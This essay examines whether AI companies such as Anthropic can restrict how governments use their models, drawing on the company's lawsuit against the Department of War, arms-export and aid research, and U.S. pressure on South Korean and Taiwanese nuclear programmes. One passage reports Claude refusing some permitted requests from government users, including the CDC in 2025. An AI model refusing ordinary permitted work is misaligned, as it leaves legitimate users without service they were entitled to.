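# Do AI Companies Gain Real Leverage Over How Governments Use Their Systems?

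## What leverage over a government customer means and what it requires

Some companies that sell artificial intelligence to governments restrict how it may be used. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic has since sued the Department of War, the Trump administration's 2025 name for the Department of Defense. According to a ruling in that case, the company's terms for military work have always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks a target and strikes it without a human deciding (*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). It is an open question whether such rules change anything a government does.

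Some AI companies say that selling to governments gives them leverage over how their systems are used. They argue that a supplier can set limits in exchange for a product the government wants, and withdraw the product if the government ignores those limits. A company that stays out, they say, has no influence and leaves the work to a less careful rival. Critics respond that a government that already has the product will use it as it sees fit and can punish a supplier that objects. They say the deal mostly makes the company complicit, meaning responsible for another's wrong because it knowingly contributed to it.

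Leverage is a supplier's ability to change what a customer does by giving, withholding or threatening to withhold supply. Most of the theory comes from decades of debate over arms exports and aid, in which both supplier and recipient are states. An AI company selling to its own government starts from a worse position, because the customer also writes the laws that govern the company.

### What an AI company sells, and how it sets limits

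A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. The ones that governments buy are mostly large language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text until they pick up the patterns of language. These models answer a typed request, or prompt, with text or computer code. With access to other software, they can also carry out a task over many steps without further direction. Each model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that needs powerful computers to run. Much of what the supplier can still do after the sale depends on who holds that file and whose computers run it.

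Companies limit use through usage policies and refusals. A usage policy is a contractual list of things customers promise not to do with the product, and it does not change the software. A refusal happens in the software, when either the model declines a request because its developers trained it to or a separate filter blocks the exchange.

Anthropic's restrictions are not the same for every buyer. ConductAtlas' *Government Customer Contract Carve-Out* restates a clause in Anthropic's general policy that lets the company write different restrictions for some government customers when it judges the contract and the safeguards adequate. By January 2026, the policy for military work had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

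### Three things people mean by influence

A company can shape the terms of a sale by getting the government to accept a limit it would rather have left out. It can shape a particular use, so that officials do not run a search or strike they wanted to run. Or it can shape the customer's wider policy, such as its doctrine on autonomous weapons or its surveillance law. People call all of these influence, but success at one is weak evidence of success at another. Anthropic got its two prohibitions into the terms, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the military usage policy as "a purely contractual limit": the company had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see what the department did with the model.

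The political scientist Keith Krause (1991), in *Military statecraft power and influence in Soviet and American arms transfer relationships*, drew a related distinction between bargaining, structural and hegemonic power, based on how the two superpowers dealt with the states they armed. Bargaining power, the familiar kind, is the ability to get a state to do something by threatening to stop shipments. *Arms as Influence* (1994) covers 191 American attempts to use arms in this way between 1950 and 1992.

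Structural power shapes the situation in which the recipient makes its choices. An air force that flies one country's jets also needs that country's parts and instructors, so some wars become hard to fight without the supplier's goodwill, even if nobody makes a threat. Guzzini (1993), in *Structural power*, describes several scholars who took up the idea because they thought a focus on bargaining alone missed important forms of power. Hegemonic power goes further and shapes what the recipient wants. Officers who trained in the patron's academies may come to see threats as the patron does, and then the two sides seldom disagree about how to use the weapons.

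An AI company could in principle have any of these kinds of power. If a ministry builds its daily work around one model, its software and habits will adapt to what that model does well, which gives the company a modest kind of structural power. The company would have hegemonic power if officials came to want its limits for their own reasons, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether they had wanted those limits all along. The companies and their critics mainly argue about bargaining power over particular uses, where the company has to get a government to give up something it wants.

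### Four conditions

Leverage over a government customer requires four things. The government must depend on the company's systems. The company must be able to detect forbidden uses. The government must believe that the company would act if it detected one. And the government must have limited means of hurting the company in return (counter-pressure).

Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) uses a list of conditions for dependence from Christian Catrina's 1988 book on arms transfers. A recipient depends heavily on its supplier when it faces a serious military threat, makes few weapons itself, buys from few sellers, has few other sellers it can afford or politically accept, and needs outside help with spare parts, training and repairs. Dependence may also restrain a recipient by itself. In *Arms Transfer Dependence and Foreign Policy Conflict*, Kinsella (1998) hypothesised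 that weapons shipments make a recipient more combative while reliance on the shipper holds it back.

Much of Catrina's list carries over to AI, usually to the supplier's disadvantage. Replacing one language model with another is far easier than replacing fighter jets, since both models take requests in ordinary language and no pilots need retraining. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives in February 2026 that the department "had many other vendors to choose from". Still, when President Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude three days later, he gave departments like Hegseth's six months to finish, so they evidently couldn't replace it immediately. A threat is strongest before substitution, which is the customer's replacement of a lost supplier with another supplier or its own product.

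The Stimson Center also points out that an exporter cannot comfortably argue both that declining a sale is pointless, because someone else will make it, and that making the sale brings influence. If the customer could easily go elsewhere, the supplier had little leverage. An AI company that uses both arguments has the same problem. Its best response is to claim a kind of influence that needs no threat, such as inducement, which means supplying first in the hope that goodwill will lead the customer to act as the company wants.

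Software for secret work differs most from other software in detection. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security users, includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.

A supplier's threat to cut off a government customer is most believable under conditionality, where supply depends on the customer's conduct and the contract states what follows a breach. An all-lawful-uses clause lets the government use a system for anything the law permits, so the supplier has no breach to detect or punish unless the government uses the system illegally.

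### The conditions as an inequality

Dependence, detection and the threat fit into one line. Treat it as an illustration, with invented numbers, of how they combine. A customer that weighs costs and gains will respect a limit if

p × q × L × (1 − s) > G

Here p is the chance that the supplier sees a breach, and q is the chance that it then acts. A cut-off means the supplier suspends or ends supply because of what the customer did. L is the customer's loss from a cut-off, and s is the share of that loss the customer can recover by using substitutes. G is what the customer gains from the forbidden use. All five are the customer's estimates, so q is low if the customer thinks the supplier is bluffing, even if the supplier would in fact walk away.

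Set G at 10 and L at 40.

| p | q | s | Expected cost of a breach | Does the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.5 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 8.1 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | No, it only equals the gain |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 32.4 | Yes |

In the top row, the weak supplier's customer has an expected loss of 2.5 from breaching the limit and a gain of 10. Better monitoring and more resolve raise the expected loss to 8.1, which is still less than the gain. No amount of either would be enough, because the customer can replace three quarters of what it loses. The remaining loss is 10, equal to the gain, and multiplying it by probabilities cannot increase it. Dependence therefore comes first. If L × (1 − s) does not exceed G, the limit will fail however closely the supplier monitors the customer and however firm its resolve.

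G deserves as much attention as the other terms. If it falls from 10 to 1, even the supplier in the top row succeeds, because the government has little interest in the forbidden use. Compliance with such a limit is poor evidence of leverage, and when a company reports that nobody has broken its rules, the reason may be that its customers had little desire to break them.

A narrow threat can give a company more leverage than a broad one. The Stimson Center argues that sweeping suspensions push a recipient towards other sellers, while narrow ones are less likely to justify switching. Suppose a broad threat would cause the customer a loss of 40, but the customer would replace all but 10 of it. If a narrow threat would cause a loss of only 15 and the customer would replace just a tenth of that, the remaining loss would be 13.5, which is more than the 10 left by the broad threat.

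The formula leaves out pride and trust. *The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation on Iraq and Pakistan during the Cold War, finds that clients often see arms cuts as deliberate insults. Their response depends on whether they have another source and whether they think the patron cares about their security or is a "fair-weather friend". Some give in, some bargain, and others endure the shortage or find new suppliers. A supplier can therefore lose leverage by using it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly argues that control over international networks lasts only while the other members think belonging is worth the risk of coercion.

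### What the customer can do in return

Counter-pressure enters the inequality through q. A supplier that sees a breach weighs what it hopes to achieve by acting against what the customer will do to it afterwards, and the customer can guess what it will decide. If fear of retaliation lowers q from 0.9 to 0.2 for the strong supplier in the bottom row, the expected cost of a breach falls from 32.4 to 7.2. The limit then fails, even though the supplier sees nearly everything and the customer has no substitute.

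Arms exporters call this reverse leverage, the customer's power over the supplier, which grows when the supplier needs the relationship more. Cato Institute researchers argue that recipients in the Middle East use it on Washington. Spindel (2023), in *Arms for influence?*, argues that security assistance rarely gives a major power leverage over its junior allies. When a junior ally complains of abandonment, the major power worries about how its other allies will interpret the complaint and sends more weapons. In the mid-1960s, King Hussein of Jordan repeatedly raised the possibility of accepting Soviet arms, and American officials concluded that they had to arm him. In Spindel's two main cases, the tactic worked for Taiwan but not for Pakistan, and she attributes the difference to how loyal an ally each could claim to have been.

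A government can use more forceful measures against a domestic company. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would bar its products from defence systems on security grounds, or to use a law that could compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's agreement with his department was worth up to $200 million over two years, while the company estimated that the full set of penalties could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone.

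Anthropic refused anyway, so counter-pressure does not always bring q to zero. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the penalties were unlawful retaliation. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerned a separate exclusion order under another statute. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared the same treatment. Penalties that frighten other suppliers lower q in future contracts.

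### What the supplier still controls after delivery

The form in which a product reaches the customer fixes much of p, and a good part of L.

| Product | Can the supplier see the use? | Can it stop a use under way? | What can it still withhold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | No; it learns from wreckage, reporters or the recipient | No | The next shipment |
| Satellite service | Partly: where terminals are and how much traffic they carry | Yes, by area or by account | The service itself |
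| Cloud-hosted model | Yes, if the contract lets it scan prompts | Yes, by filter or suspension | The service itself |
| Model on a closed network | No | No | The next model, and technical help |
| Open weights | No | No | Only future releases |

Aircraft fall somewhere between a bomb and a service, because a jet soon stops flying without spare parts. Spindel quotes a Lockheed Martin vice president who said that the buyer of an aeroplane also buys "a supplier and a supply line".

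In a cloud deployment, the model runs on servers that the company or its partner operates and can update. This puts the company in much the same position as a satellite operator, except that it can see more of how the customer uses the system. The company may still have less control than the technology allows, because a partner may run the servers and the contract may bar the company from reading prompts.

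A model on a closed network, a government system with no outside access, is closer to the bomb. Anthropic cannot see prompts to the model, alter it or shut it down. The model also doesn't wear out, so the company has nothing like spare parts to withhold. It can withhold the next model, which gives it some leverage while models improve quickly, but this doesn't stop the government from using the current one. If the strong supplier's p is 0.1, to allow for leaks and press reports, the expected cost of a breach drops to 3.6, even with no substitute available. If a model has open weights, meaning anyone can download its files and run it without its maker, the supplier has little leverage beyond licence terms. Anyone with the files can also retrain the model until it stops refusing.

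Refusals are built into the model, so they work without monitoring, even on a closed network. They restrict use but are not strictly leverage, because they involve no threat. The D.C. Circuit counted them against Anthropic, noting that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for instance, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. The military tests each new Claude model before approving it, so its officials can find many refusals in advance and then ask for changes or buy from another company.

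## What studies of conditional arms and aid have found

Researchers have studied supplier leverage mostly in the case of the United States, the world's largest arms exporter, and their results seem to conflict. Some find that supplying arms brings influence, while others find that governments receiving American military aid cooperate less than governments receiving none. They disagree partly because they measured different things, and partly because suppliers choose which governments to arm and which disputes to press, which distorts simple comparisons.

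### When arms bring compliance

In *Arms as Influence*, John Sislin classed 191 American attempts to use arms for influence as successes or failures. He tested sixteen possible explanations for the results with logit analysis, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome when the others stay the same. Attempts succeeded more often when the United States used promises or rewards, when it wanted a change in the recipient's foreign policy, when civilians governed the recipient, and when it supplied more of the recipient's arms. They also succeeded more often in the first half of the Cold War, when the United States was generally more powerful.

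The result on the American share of arms is what one would expect if leverage depends on how much the recipient relies on the supplier. The advantage of promises is harder to interpret. A reward may let the recipient's leaders comply without looking defeated, but the United States may also have made promises to governments that were already close to agreeing and used threats in the harder cases. A government can usually change its foreign policy without weakening its hold on power, while a demand to restrain the army or hold an election may threaten that hold, so G in the inequality is smaller for foreign policy demands.

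The main weakness of Sislin's study is that its data include only attempts that were made and recorded. Its yes-or-no outcome measure also doesn't distinguish a large concession from one that barely qualified.

Kinsella tested whether dependence on arms suppliers restrains a government even when the suppliers make no attempt to influence it. A government that buys most of its weapons from one or two suppliers may avoid starting a regional crisis for fear of running short during it. The study covered nine states in long-running rivalries during the Cold War, using a model in which the effect of dependence on conflict varies with the volume of arms imports. For some of the nine, larger shipments went with a more aggressive foreign policy, and dependence weakened that effect. Realistic changes in these variables shifted the level of conflict by 5 to 25 percent of its average.

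The effect Kinsella found was modest and appeared in only some of nine states, all of which had a standing enemy. A government that worries about running out of shells will fight less in general, including in wars its supplier approves of. Kinsella's result is not evidence that the supplier could steer it away from one particular target.

### Military aid and reverse leverage

Sullivan, Tessman and Li (2011), in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*, compared three models of what Washington gets in return for military aid. Under "arms for influence", cooperation rises with aid, because Washington rewards governments that help and cuts aid to those that don't. Under the "lonely superpower" model, leaders who depend heavily on American money defy Washington because they don't want to look like puppets. Under "reverse leverage", Washington gives more aid to governments it needs more,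 perhaps for bases, oil or intelligence.

The study covers 1990 to 2004 and measures cooperation with events data, which are coded records of what governments did to and with one another. It controls for how similar the two countries' preferences already were, to avoid attributing to aid cooperation that would have happened anyway. Tessman and Sullivan's earlier version of the study, *Bang for the Buck?*, also estimates at once how aid may change cooperation and how cooperation may change aid. It adds Heckman selection models, which first estimate which countries get aid at all and then correct the main result for that selection.

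The results mostly fit reverse leverage. Governments that received American military aid cooperated less than those that received none, and more aid generally went with less cooperation. According to Scholars Strategy Network's *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?*, a summary for policymakers, some recipients became more cooperative as their aid grew, but formal allies were less likely to. Contrary to a carrot-and-stick policy, Washington tended to reduce aid in the years after a recipient became more cooperative and often increased it after a recipient became less cooperative.

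If defiance often brings more aid, a recipient should put q, the chance that the supplier acts on a breach, close to zero. The study therefore shows little about what an enforced threat would do, because Washington so seldom enforced one, but it is better evidence against inducement. Its measure of cooperation is also very broad, so a government that granted the one thing Washington most wanted, such as an air base, could still score as uncooperative if the two quarrelled about everything else.

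*Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026) tries to explain why larger amounts of conditional military aid are associated with less security cooperation. It proposes a new explanation, in which counterterrorism assistance serves as insurance.

Junior allies can win arms by complaining of abandonment, a tactic Spindel calls loyalty coercion. It requires an audience whose opinion matters to the patron.

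In the 1970s, as Washington opened relations with mainland China, Taiwanese leaders stressed their loyalty and warned that American allies in Europe were watching. In December 1972 the United States approved local production of the F-5E fighter, which Taiwan had been requesting for a year and a half. American arms sales to Taiwan rose from $139.4 million in 1977 to $209 million in 1980, even though Washington ended formal relations in 1979 and each transfer irritated Beijing. Henry Kissinger, who led the opening to China, said that "the US does not need Taiwan" and that the problem was how a sudden reversal would look to other countries.

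Pakistan had more strategic value to Washington than Taiwan did, but it got less out of this tactic. Ayub Khan, then Pakistan's army chief and later its president, told an American official in 1955 that he could not trust the Americans' word and that other governments in the region were watching. But he also repeatedly threatened to realign with China, which made it hard to present Pakistan as a wronged ally. Pakistan asked for the F-104 fighter seven times between 1959 and 1961 before it got any.

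Spindel worked from American archives, so she has good evidence of what officials told each other. Her evidence about causes is weaker, because officials may cite nervous allies to support a decision they made for other reasons. She picked one success and one failure, which can show how the tactic works but not how often it succeeds.

### Why a count of threats is misleading

Studies that count threats can understate a supplier's influence because they miss governments that comply without being threatened. In a hypothetical case, a supplier arms 100 governments, and each is tempted to do something the supplier forbids. Sixty drop the idea because they expect a cut-off, so the supplier never threatens them. The other forty go ahead, the supplier threatens all of them, and ten back down. A researcher who codes the threats will find a success rate of 25 percent, though the supplier changed what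 seventy governments did.

The error can also overstate the supplier's influence. If it threatens only the fifteen governments that look most likely to yield, and the same ten do, its recorded success rate is 67 percent, even though another 25 governments break the rule without being threatened.

This also makes it harder to learn why threats succeed. Highly dependent recipients are the most likely to give in silently, so those that remain in the data are unusually determined or have an unusual amount to gain. The data should therefore understate how much dependence helps the supplier. Sislin still found that dependence helped, which makes that result more convincing than most of the others.

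A supplier can always claim that its rules prevented abuses nobody saw, and an AI company can claim the same about its usage policy. Testing the claim would require evidence from the customer's side, such as a record of a plan that officials dropped because they feared losing the supplier.

Comparing governments that get arms or aid with governments that don't raises a separate problem. Suppliers often arm difficult partners on purpose, because that is where the security problems are. Cato Institute researchers scored the 167 countries that bought American weapons between 2002 and 2016 on fragility, repression, terrorism and conflict. On average, the riskiest buyers bought more than the least risky. The 28 buyers in active, high-level conflicts bought an average of $2.94 billion in weapons, against roughly $1.2 billion for all buyers. The researchers were criticising Washington's risk assessments,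 but their figures also show why a raw correlation between American arms and bad behaviour proves little about whether the arms caused it.

A friendly government might score 80 out of 100 for cooperation and receive no aid, while a difficult one scores 30, receives aid because it is difficult, and rises to 40. The aid increased its cooperation, but it still scores only half as high as the government that received none.

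Sullivan, Tessman and Li controlled for prior preferences partly to avoid this mistake. These controls work only as well as researchers can measure US officials' reasons for choosing recipients. If officials sent money to a government because they privately expected it to drift away from the United States, public data will capture that expectation poorly, and some of the later drift will look like an effect of the money.

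### A natural experiment with European aid

One way around this is to find aid that rose for reasons unrelated to the recipient's conduct. Carnegie and Marinov (2017), in *Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion*, used the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet. The presidency passes to a different member government every six months, in an order that the members fix well in advance. The government that holds it from July to December presides over the Council's work on the following year's budget. It schedules the meetings, shapes the agenda and can threaten a veto. Former colonial powers tend to favour their former colonies, so a country may get more EU aid because its former coloniser held the presidency during those months, whatever its own government had been doing.

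The method, which Iannantuoni (2021), in *Strategy and Volatility in Foreign Aid Allocation*, sets out in detail, has two stages. In simplified form:

Stage 1: log(aid in year t − 1) = γ × C + country effect + year effect

Stage 2: rights or democracy in year t = β × (aid predicted by stage 1) + country effect + year effect

C equals 1 if the recipient's former coloniser held the presidency from July to December of year t − 2, and 0 otherwise. The first stage isolates the part of the aid that results from the rotation, and the second tests whether that part predicts how the recipient behaves a year later. Country effects remove lasting differences between recipients, and year effects remove changes common to all of them. If the rotation is as good as random, β is the effect of the extra aid and cannot simply reflect donors rewarding good behaviour.

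Carnegie and Marinov found that the extra aid improved both human rights and democracy, but the improvement faded soon after the extra money did. Drawing on the timing of events, qualitative evidence and theory, they credit conditionality, meaning that recipients had more to lose by misbehaving while more money was on offer. The rotation varies the amount of aid but not the conditions attached to it, so the effect of those conditions is inferred rather than tested directly.

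Iannantuoni reanalysed the design and found it less reliable than it first looks. Some former colonisers did not give their old colonies more aid when they held the presidency, and some former colonies got no extra aid, so the average increase may come from a few relationships. Iannantuoni then widened the first stage to cover the presiding government's aid preferences in general. Extra aid still improved one human rights index, but it had no significant effect on a second human rights index or on a standard measure of democracy. Iannantuoni calls these findings preliminary, but a result that appears on only one of two human rights indices is weak evidence that conditions improve how governments treat people.

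Because the gains faded, they look like a result of bargaining power. Recipients behaved somewhat better while more money was at stake, then returned to their earlier behavior. If European aid had changed what those governments wanted, more of the improvement would probably have lasted.

Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, studied whether recipients believed donors' threats to withdraw aid. During the Cold War, Western donors wanted African governments to democratise but also wanted to keep them out of the Soviet camp, so a ruler could reasonably guess that donors would not cut off aid over a rigged election. Dunning reanalysed an earlier study of sub-Saharan Africa covering 1975 to 1997 and found that aid's small positive effect on democracy was limited to the years after the Cold War. The timing fits the credibility argument, but it also fits other explanations. The end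 of Soviet support weakened many African governments at the same time, and a weak government may concede elections whatever its donors say.

A later paper, *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015), supports the break between the Cold War and the years after it. Using data from 1973 to 2010, it links aid with a lower chance of democratic change only during the Cold War. Afterward, though, undemocratic recipients of particular strategic importance could still use aid to resist change. Sullivan, Tessman and Li found something similar for military aid. A donor that needs a recipient cannot easily punish it, even when the donor has no rival superpower.

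### How readily states change suppliers

Suppliers usually justify their reluctance to attach conditions by saying that if they don't sell, someone else will. Miller (2026), in *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?*, argues that Washington's fear of partners turning to Chinese, Russian and Iranian arms makes their threats to hedge credible, which prevents Washington from imposing conditions. Miller adds that military aid tends to be most effective when it is conditional. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin because Washington has seldom held recipients to its conditions.

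The Stimson Center tested the fear that cutting off arms drives buyers to rival suppliers, using two countries whose American arms Washington had cut. Pakistan comes closer to confirming it. Whenever the United States suspended supply, Pakistan's purchases from China jumped, and China has been its largest source of arms since the 1960s. But for most of that time China sold it small arms and other simple equipment, which did not replace American aircraft. Pakistan bought almost nothing from the Soviet Union, the only other exporter with comparable technology, because changing sides in the Cold War was too difficult. It also kept making narrow concessions to Washington to keep its F-16 fighters supplied.

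Turkey switched arms suppliers less than one would expect. After Turkey occupied part of Cyprus, Congress imposed an arms embargo that lasted from 1975 to 1978. Neither the embargo nor later disputes led Turkey to buy much more from American rivals, and when it could not buy from the United States it mostly bought from other NATO members. Turkey later bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system, and Washington expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme. Turkey responded by pressing for more American F-16s and, as of the Stimson Center's 2023 brief, had not switched on the Russian system.

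The embargo's one lasting effect was that Turkey began investing in its own arms industry. Over the following decades, it cut the foreign share of its defence equipment from 70 percent to 30 percent. A supplier that cuts off a customer may therefore keep that customer for years, but the next cut-off may do less harm. Turkey remained dependent on the United States, but the Stimson Center lists Turkish actions in Syria, in the Mediterranean and inside NATO that went against American wishes, and finds it hard to identify any influence that the dependence gave Washington. Its evidence is a short review with two case studies and a few interviews, and it calls for larger statistical studies.

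*Arming the new Sheriff in Town* (Mehrl 2025) examines whether a country orders fewer weapons from its existing suppliers after its leader changes. The data cover 1950 to 2022 and include each pair of countries with a recent history of arms orders. In nearly all the models, new leaders did not disrupt these relationships, though Mehrl had expected them to, as they do alliances and trade. When a different ruling coalition took over, orders became 1.5 percent less likely in the most complete model, which Mehrl considers negligible. The results suggest that arms relationships tend to last, but a change of leader is a much milder shock than a cut-off, so the study can't show what recipients do when a supplier punishes them.

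Mehrl's opening example shows the limits of refusing to supply arms. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, several earlier suppliers, including Israel and South Korea, dropped out of the published records, but Russia, China, Singapore, India and Thailand continued to supply the country. The generals didn't need new suppliers because they had never relied on only one.

What happens after an actual cut is the subject of *The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence*, the University of Chicago dissertation. It follows repeated cuts to Iraq between 1958 and 1982 and to Pakistan between 1947 and 1981, using records from six supplier countries. The two conditions that it says shape a client's response most naturally combine like this:

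| | Client has another source | Client has no other source |
|---|---|---|
| Client thinks the patron is committed | Bargains, using the other source as a threat | Gives in |
| Client thinks the patron is a fair-weather friend | Moves to the other source | Endures the shortage |

The argument that someone else will supply the client applies only to the bottom left of the table, but the supplier reliably gets its way only in the top right. If a client endures the shortage, the supplier changes nothing even though it has kept competitors out. Both clients fit the theory, but they were choosing between Cold War blocs. The table might look different for a country that could buy from a dozen neutral sellers.

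A supplier's leverage also depends on the type of product. The Stimson Center contrasts small arms, which factories all over the world make to a similar standard, with advanced fighters, which few countries can build and which don't fit easily into another supplier's systems. Frontier AI models are like fighters in that few companies make them, but closer to small arms in how easily a customer can replace them.

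### What the studies support together

Findings about the Cold War appear to conflict. Sislin found that American influence worked best in the first half of the period, and Miller argues that junior partners gave way because they had few other protectors, but Dunning found that the same rivalry made Western threats not credible. What was demanded probably explains some of the difference, since the attempts Sislin studied worked best on foreign policy, while donors in Africa were asking rulers to risk losing power. The rest depends on which side had more to fear from a break. Allies with nowhere else to go needed American support, while governments that Washington feared losing to Moscow could largely do as they liked.

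On that reading, the best-supported finding is that arms and money don't secure cooperation if the supplier needs the recipient too much to withhold them. The evidence that enforced conditions work is thinner, consisting mainly of Sislin's coded attempts, Dunning's before-and-after comparison and a natural experiment whose result depends on which index is used. All of it suggests that a supplier can win limited concessions from a dependent recipient, and the European evidence suggests that these concessions last about as long as the pressure does.

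The finding that should worry AI companies most is reverse leverage. The United States was a superpower dealing with much weaker states, yet it often answered their defiance with more aid because it needed bases or feared for its reputation. A company selling to its own government is much the weaker party, and may need the contract or the resulting goodwill at least as badly.

These researchers measured foreign policy concessions, conflict, general cooperation, rights and democracy. None measured how a government uses a product it already has, which is what AI companies say they can influence. Spindel touches on this when explaining why suppliers hesitate to send arms at all. She writes that a supplier may forbid the use of its weapons in a certain place or against a certain enemy, but the recipient can ignore the restriction once it has them.

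## South Korea and Taiwan: threats that stopped nuclear weapons programmes

In the 1970s the United States got South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on it for protection, to give up work that could have led to nuclear weapons. American archives have since released many of the cables in which officials set out their demands and threats, so readers can follow both cases step by step, which the statistical studies of arms and aid don't allow.

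Both disputes began with reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Plutonium can be reused in power reactors, but it can also be used in bombs, so a government can buy a reprocessing plant for peaceful reasons, or claim to, and later use it to make weapons.

### South Korea's French plant

President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the Nixon administration decided to withdraw about 20,000 of the roughly 60,000 American troops in South Korea. Declassified documents in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) show how the US government found out and responded. In late 1974 American officials learned that South Korea was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France. By January 1975 US intelligence agencies had concluded that South Korea could have nuclear weapons,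 and missiles to carry them, within ten years.

The Americans dealt with the other suppliers before they confronted Park. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, pressed it to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept international inspections. Park's government ratified it in April 1975. A French official said that France would not object to cancelling the reprocessing plant if the company building it recovered its costs. Washington also got South Korea to accept an American veto on reprocessing fuel from American-supplied reactors, which left the plant with much less to process.

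Richard Sneider, the American ambassador, then asked the South Koreans to cancel the contract. On 8 September the acting foreign minister refused, saying that the plant was for study and that Japan was doing the same. Sneider replied that South Korea was endangering an American loan for Kori 2, its second American-built power reactor. In October the South Korean ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small to matter for weapons. American officials answered that it would produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador called the point "devastating" and conceded that his government might have to cancel if Washington insisted, but South Korea refused again.

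Kissinger's advisers now feared that South Korea would buy French reactors as well, though they also suspected it was bluffing. In December Kissinger chose to increase the pressure, starting with the prime minister and going to Park if necessary. On 14 January 1976, according to a cable released through the National Security Archive, the deputy prime minister said his government had come a "long way" towards cancelling and asked the Americans not to rush it. Park gave up the plan soon afterwards. *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon, 2008) reports that South Korean foreign ministry papers also date his decision to early 1976 and attribute it to American opposition.

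### What Washington threatened

The best-documented threat concerned reactors. According to another cable from the National Security Archive, the administration would penalise South Korea by withdrawing its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for the Kori 2 reactor and refusing permission to reprocess American fuel. The cable also warns of serious damage to future nuclear cooperation.

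It is less clear whether Washington also threatened the alliance. Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* describes a threat to rupture it, but Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, finds no document in which an American official plainly threatened to end it. In one well-known story, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned of a review of the whole relationship, but the story rests on a 1995 interview and places the warning in May 1976, months after Park had given up the plant. Lanoszka puts more trust in a note by the British ambassador in Seoul, whom Sneider told that he had orders to warn Park that the United States would cut off all economic assistance and withdraw its nuclear weapons from South Korea. Those penalties would have been severe, but they would have left the alliance and the American troops in place.

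*Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* describes a competing interpretation, in which Park was already willing to stop in return for compensation and delayed his decision so that he could bargain for it. If so, the threats met less resistance than the cables suggest. Both accounts may be partly right, since a government can bargain over compensation while giving in to a threat. The question is hard to settle because South Korean records of Park's reasoning may not exist.

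South Korea was still interested in the bomb after giving up the plant. Two of Kissinger's staff had warned him in 1975 that the reasons for wanting one would remain. Jimmy Carter then won the 1976 election after promising to withdraw all American forces from the country. In December 1976 Park's government set up an institute to research reprocessing and fuel production. A CIA report of June 1978 found that officials in the nuclear research community wanted to keep the weapons option open even while deferring to American wishes. Lanoszka also notes that South Korean experiments in plutonium separation and uranium enrichment broke international inspection rules in the 1980s. South Korea never built a weapon, and its agreements with the United States still forbid it to reprocess.

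### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan took much longer, because its leaders kept making promises that its nuclear scientists did not keep. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) recounts that Taiwan had a Canadian research reactor of the same model as the one that fuelled India's first nuclear test in 1974. In 1973 Washington learned that Taiwan had approached Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant. It sent a team of experts, who warned that American nuclear cooperation was at risk. Taiwan's foreign minister assured them that his government had dropped the idea.

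By September 1976 the State Department had evidence that Taiwan's nuclear research institute was still secretly seeking reprocessing technology. The American ambassador, Leonard Unger, raised this with Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, and Taiwan pledged in writing to stop all work related to reprocessing. Chiang also offered to host American scientists at Taiwan's expense and let them work anywhere in the nuclear field. Four months later the institute was in contact with a Dutch firm about reprocessing.

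The United States responded by sending a team in January 1977, which concluded that much of the institute's work was more relevant to explosives than to electricity. Someone, probably an international inspector, then reported that the reactor's fuel pond had an exit that the safeguards did not cover. In March Washington made far broader demands, telling Taiwan to suspend the reactor, hand over its plutonium, end all work that could lead to weapons material and avoid anything else that the United States judged useful for a bomb. Chiang accepted in April. Taiwan closed the suspect laboratory and shut down the reactor, which restarted in 1978 on American conditions.

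In the summer of 1978 another American team found signs that a military research institute had been secretly enriching uranium. Chiang, by then president, complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but he gave his firmest assurance yet that Taiwan would not develop nuclear weapons. The next team, in May 1979, apparently found nothing worrying, even though the United States had just ended formal relations with Taiwan.

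The last confrontation came in January 1988, when the research institute's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, disappeared with his family. The CIA had recruited agents inside the institute, and his disappearance exposed some of the evidence. American officials then found that the institute had a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material, in violation of the earlier understandings. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium. Washington insisted that Taiwan dismantle the hot cell and permanently shut down the reactor, and that its new president, Lee Teng-hui, sign another pledge.

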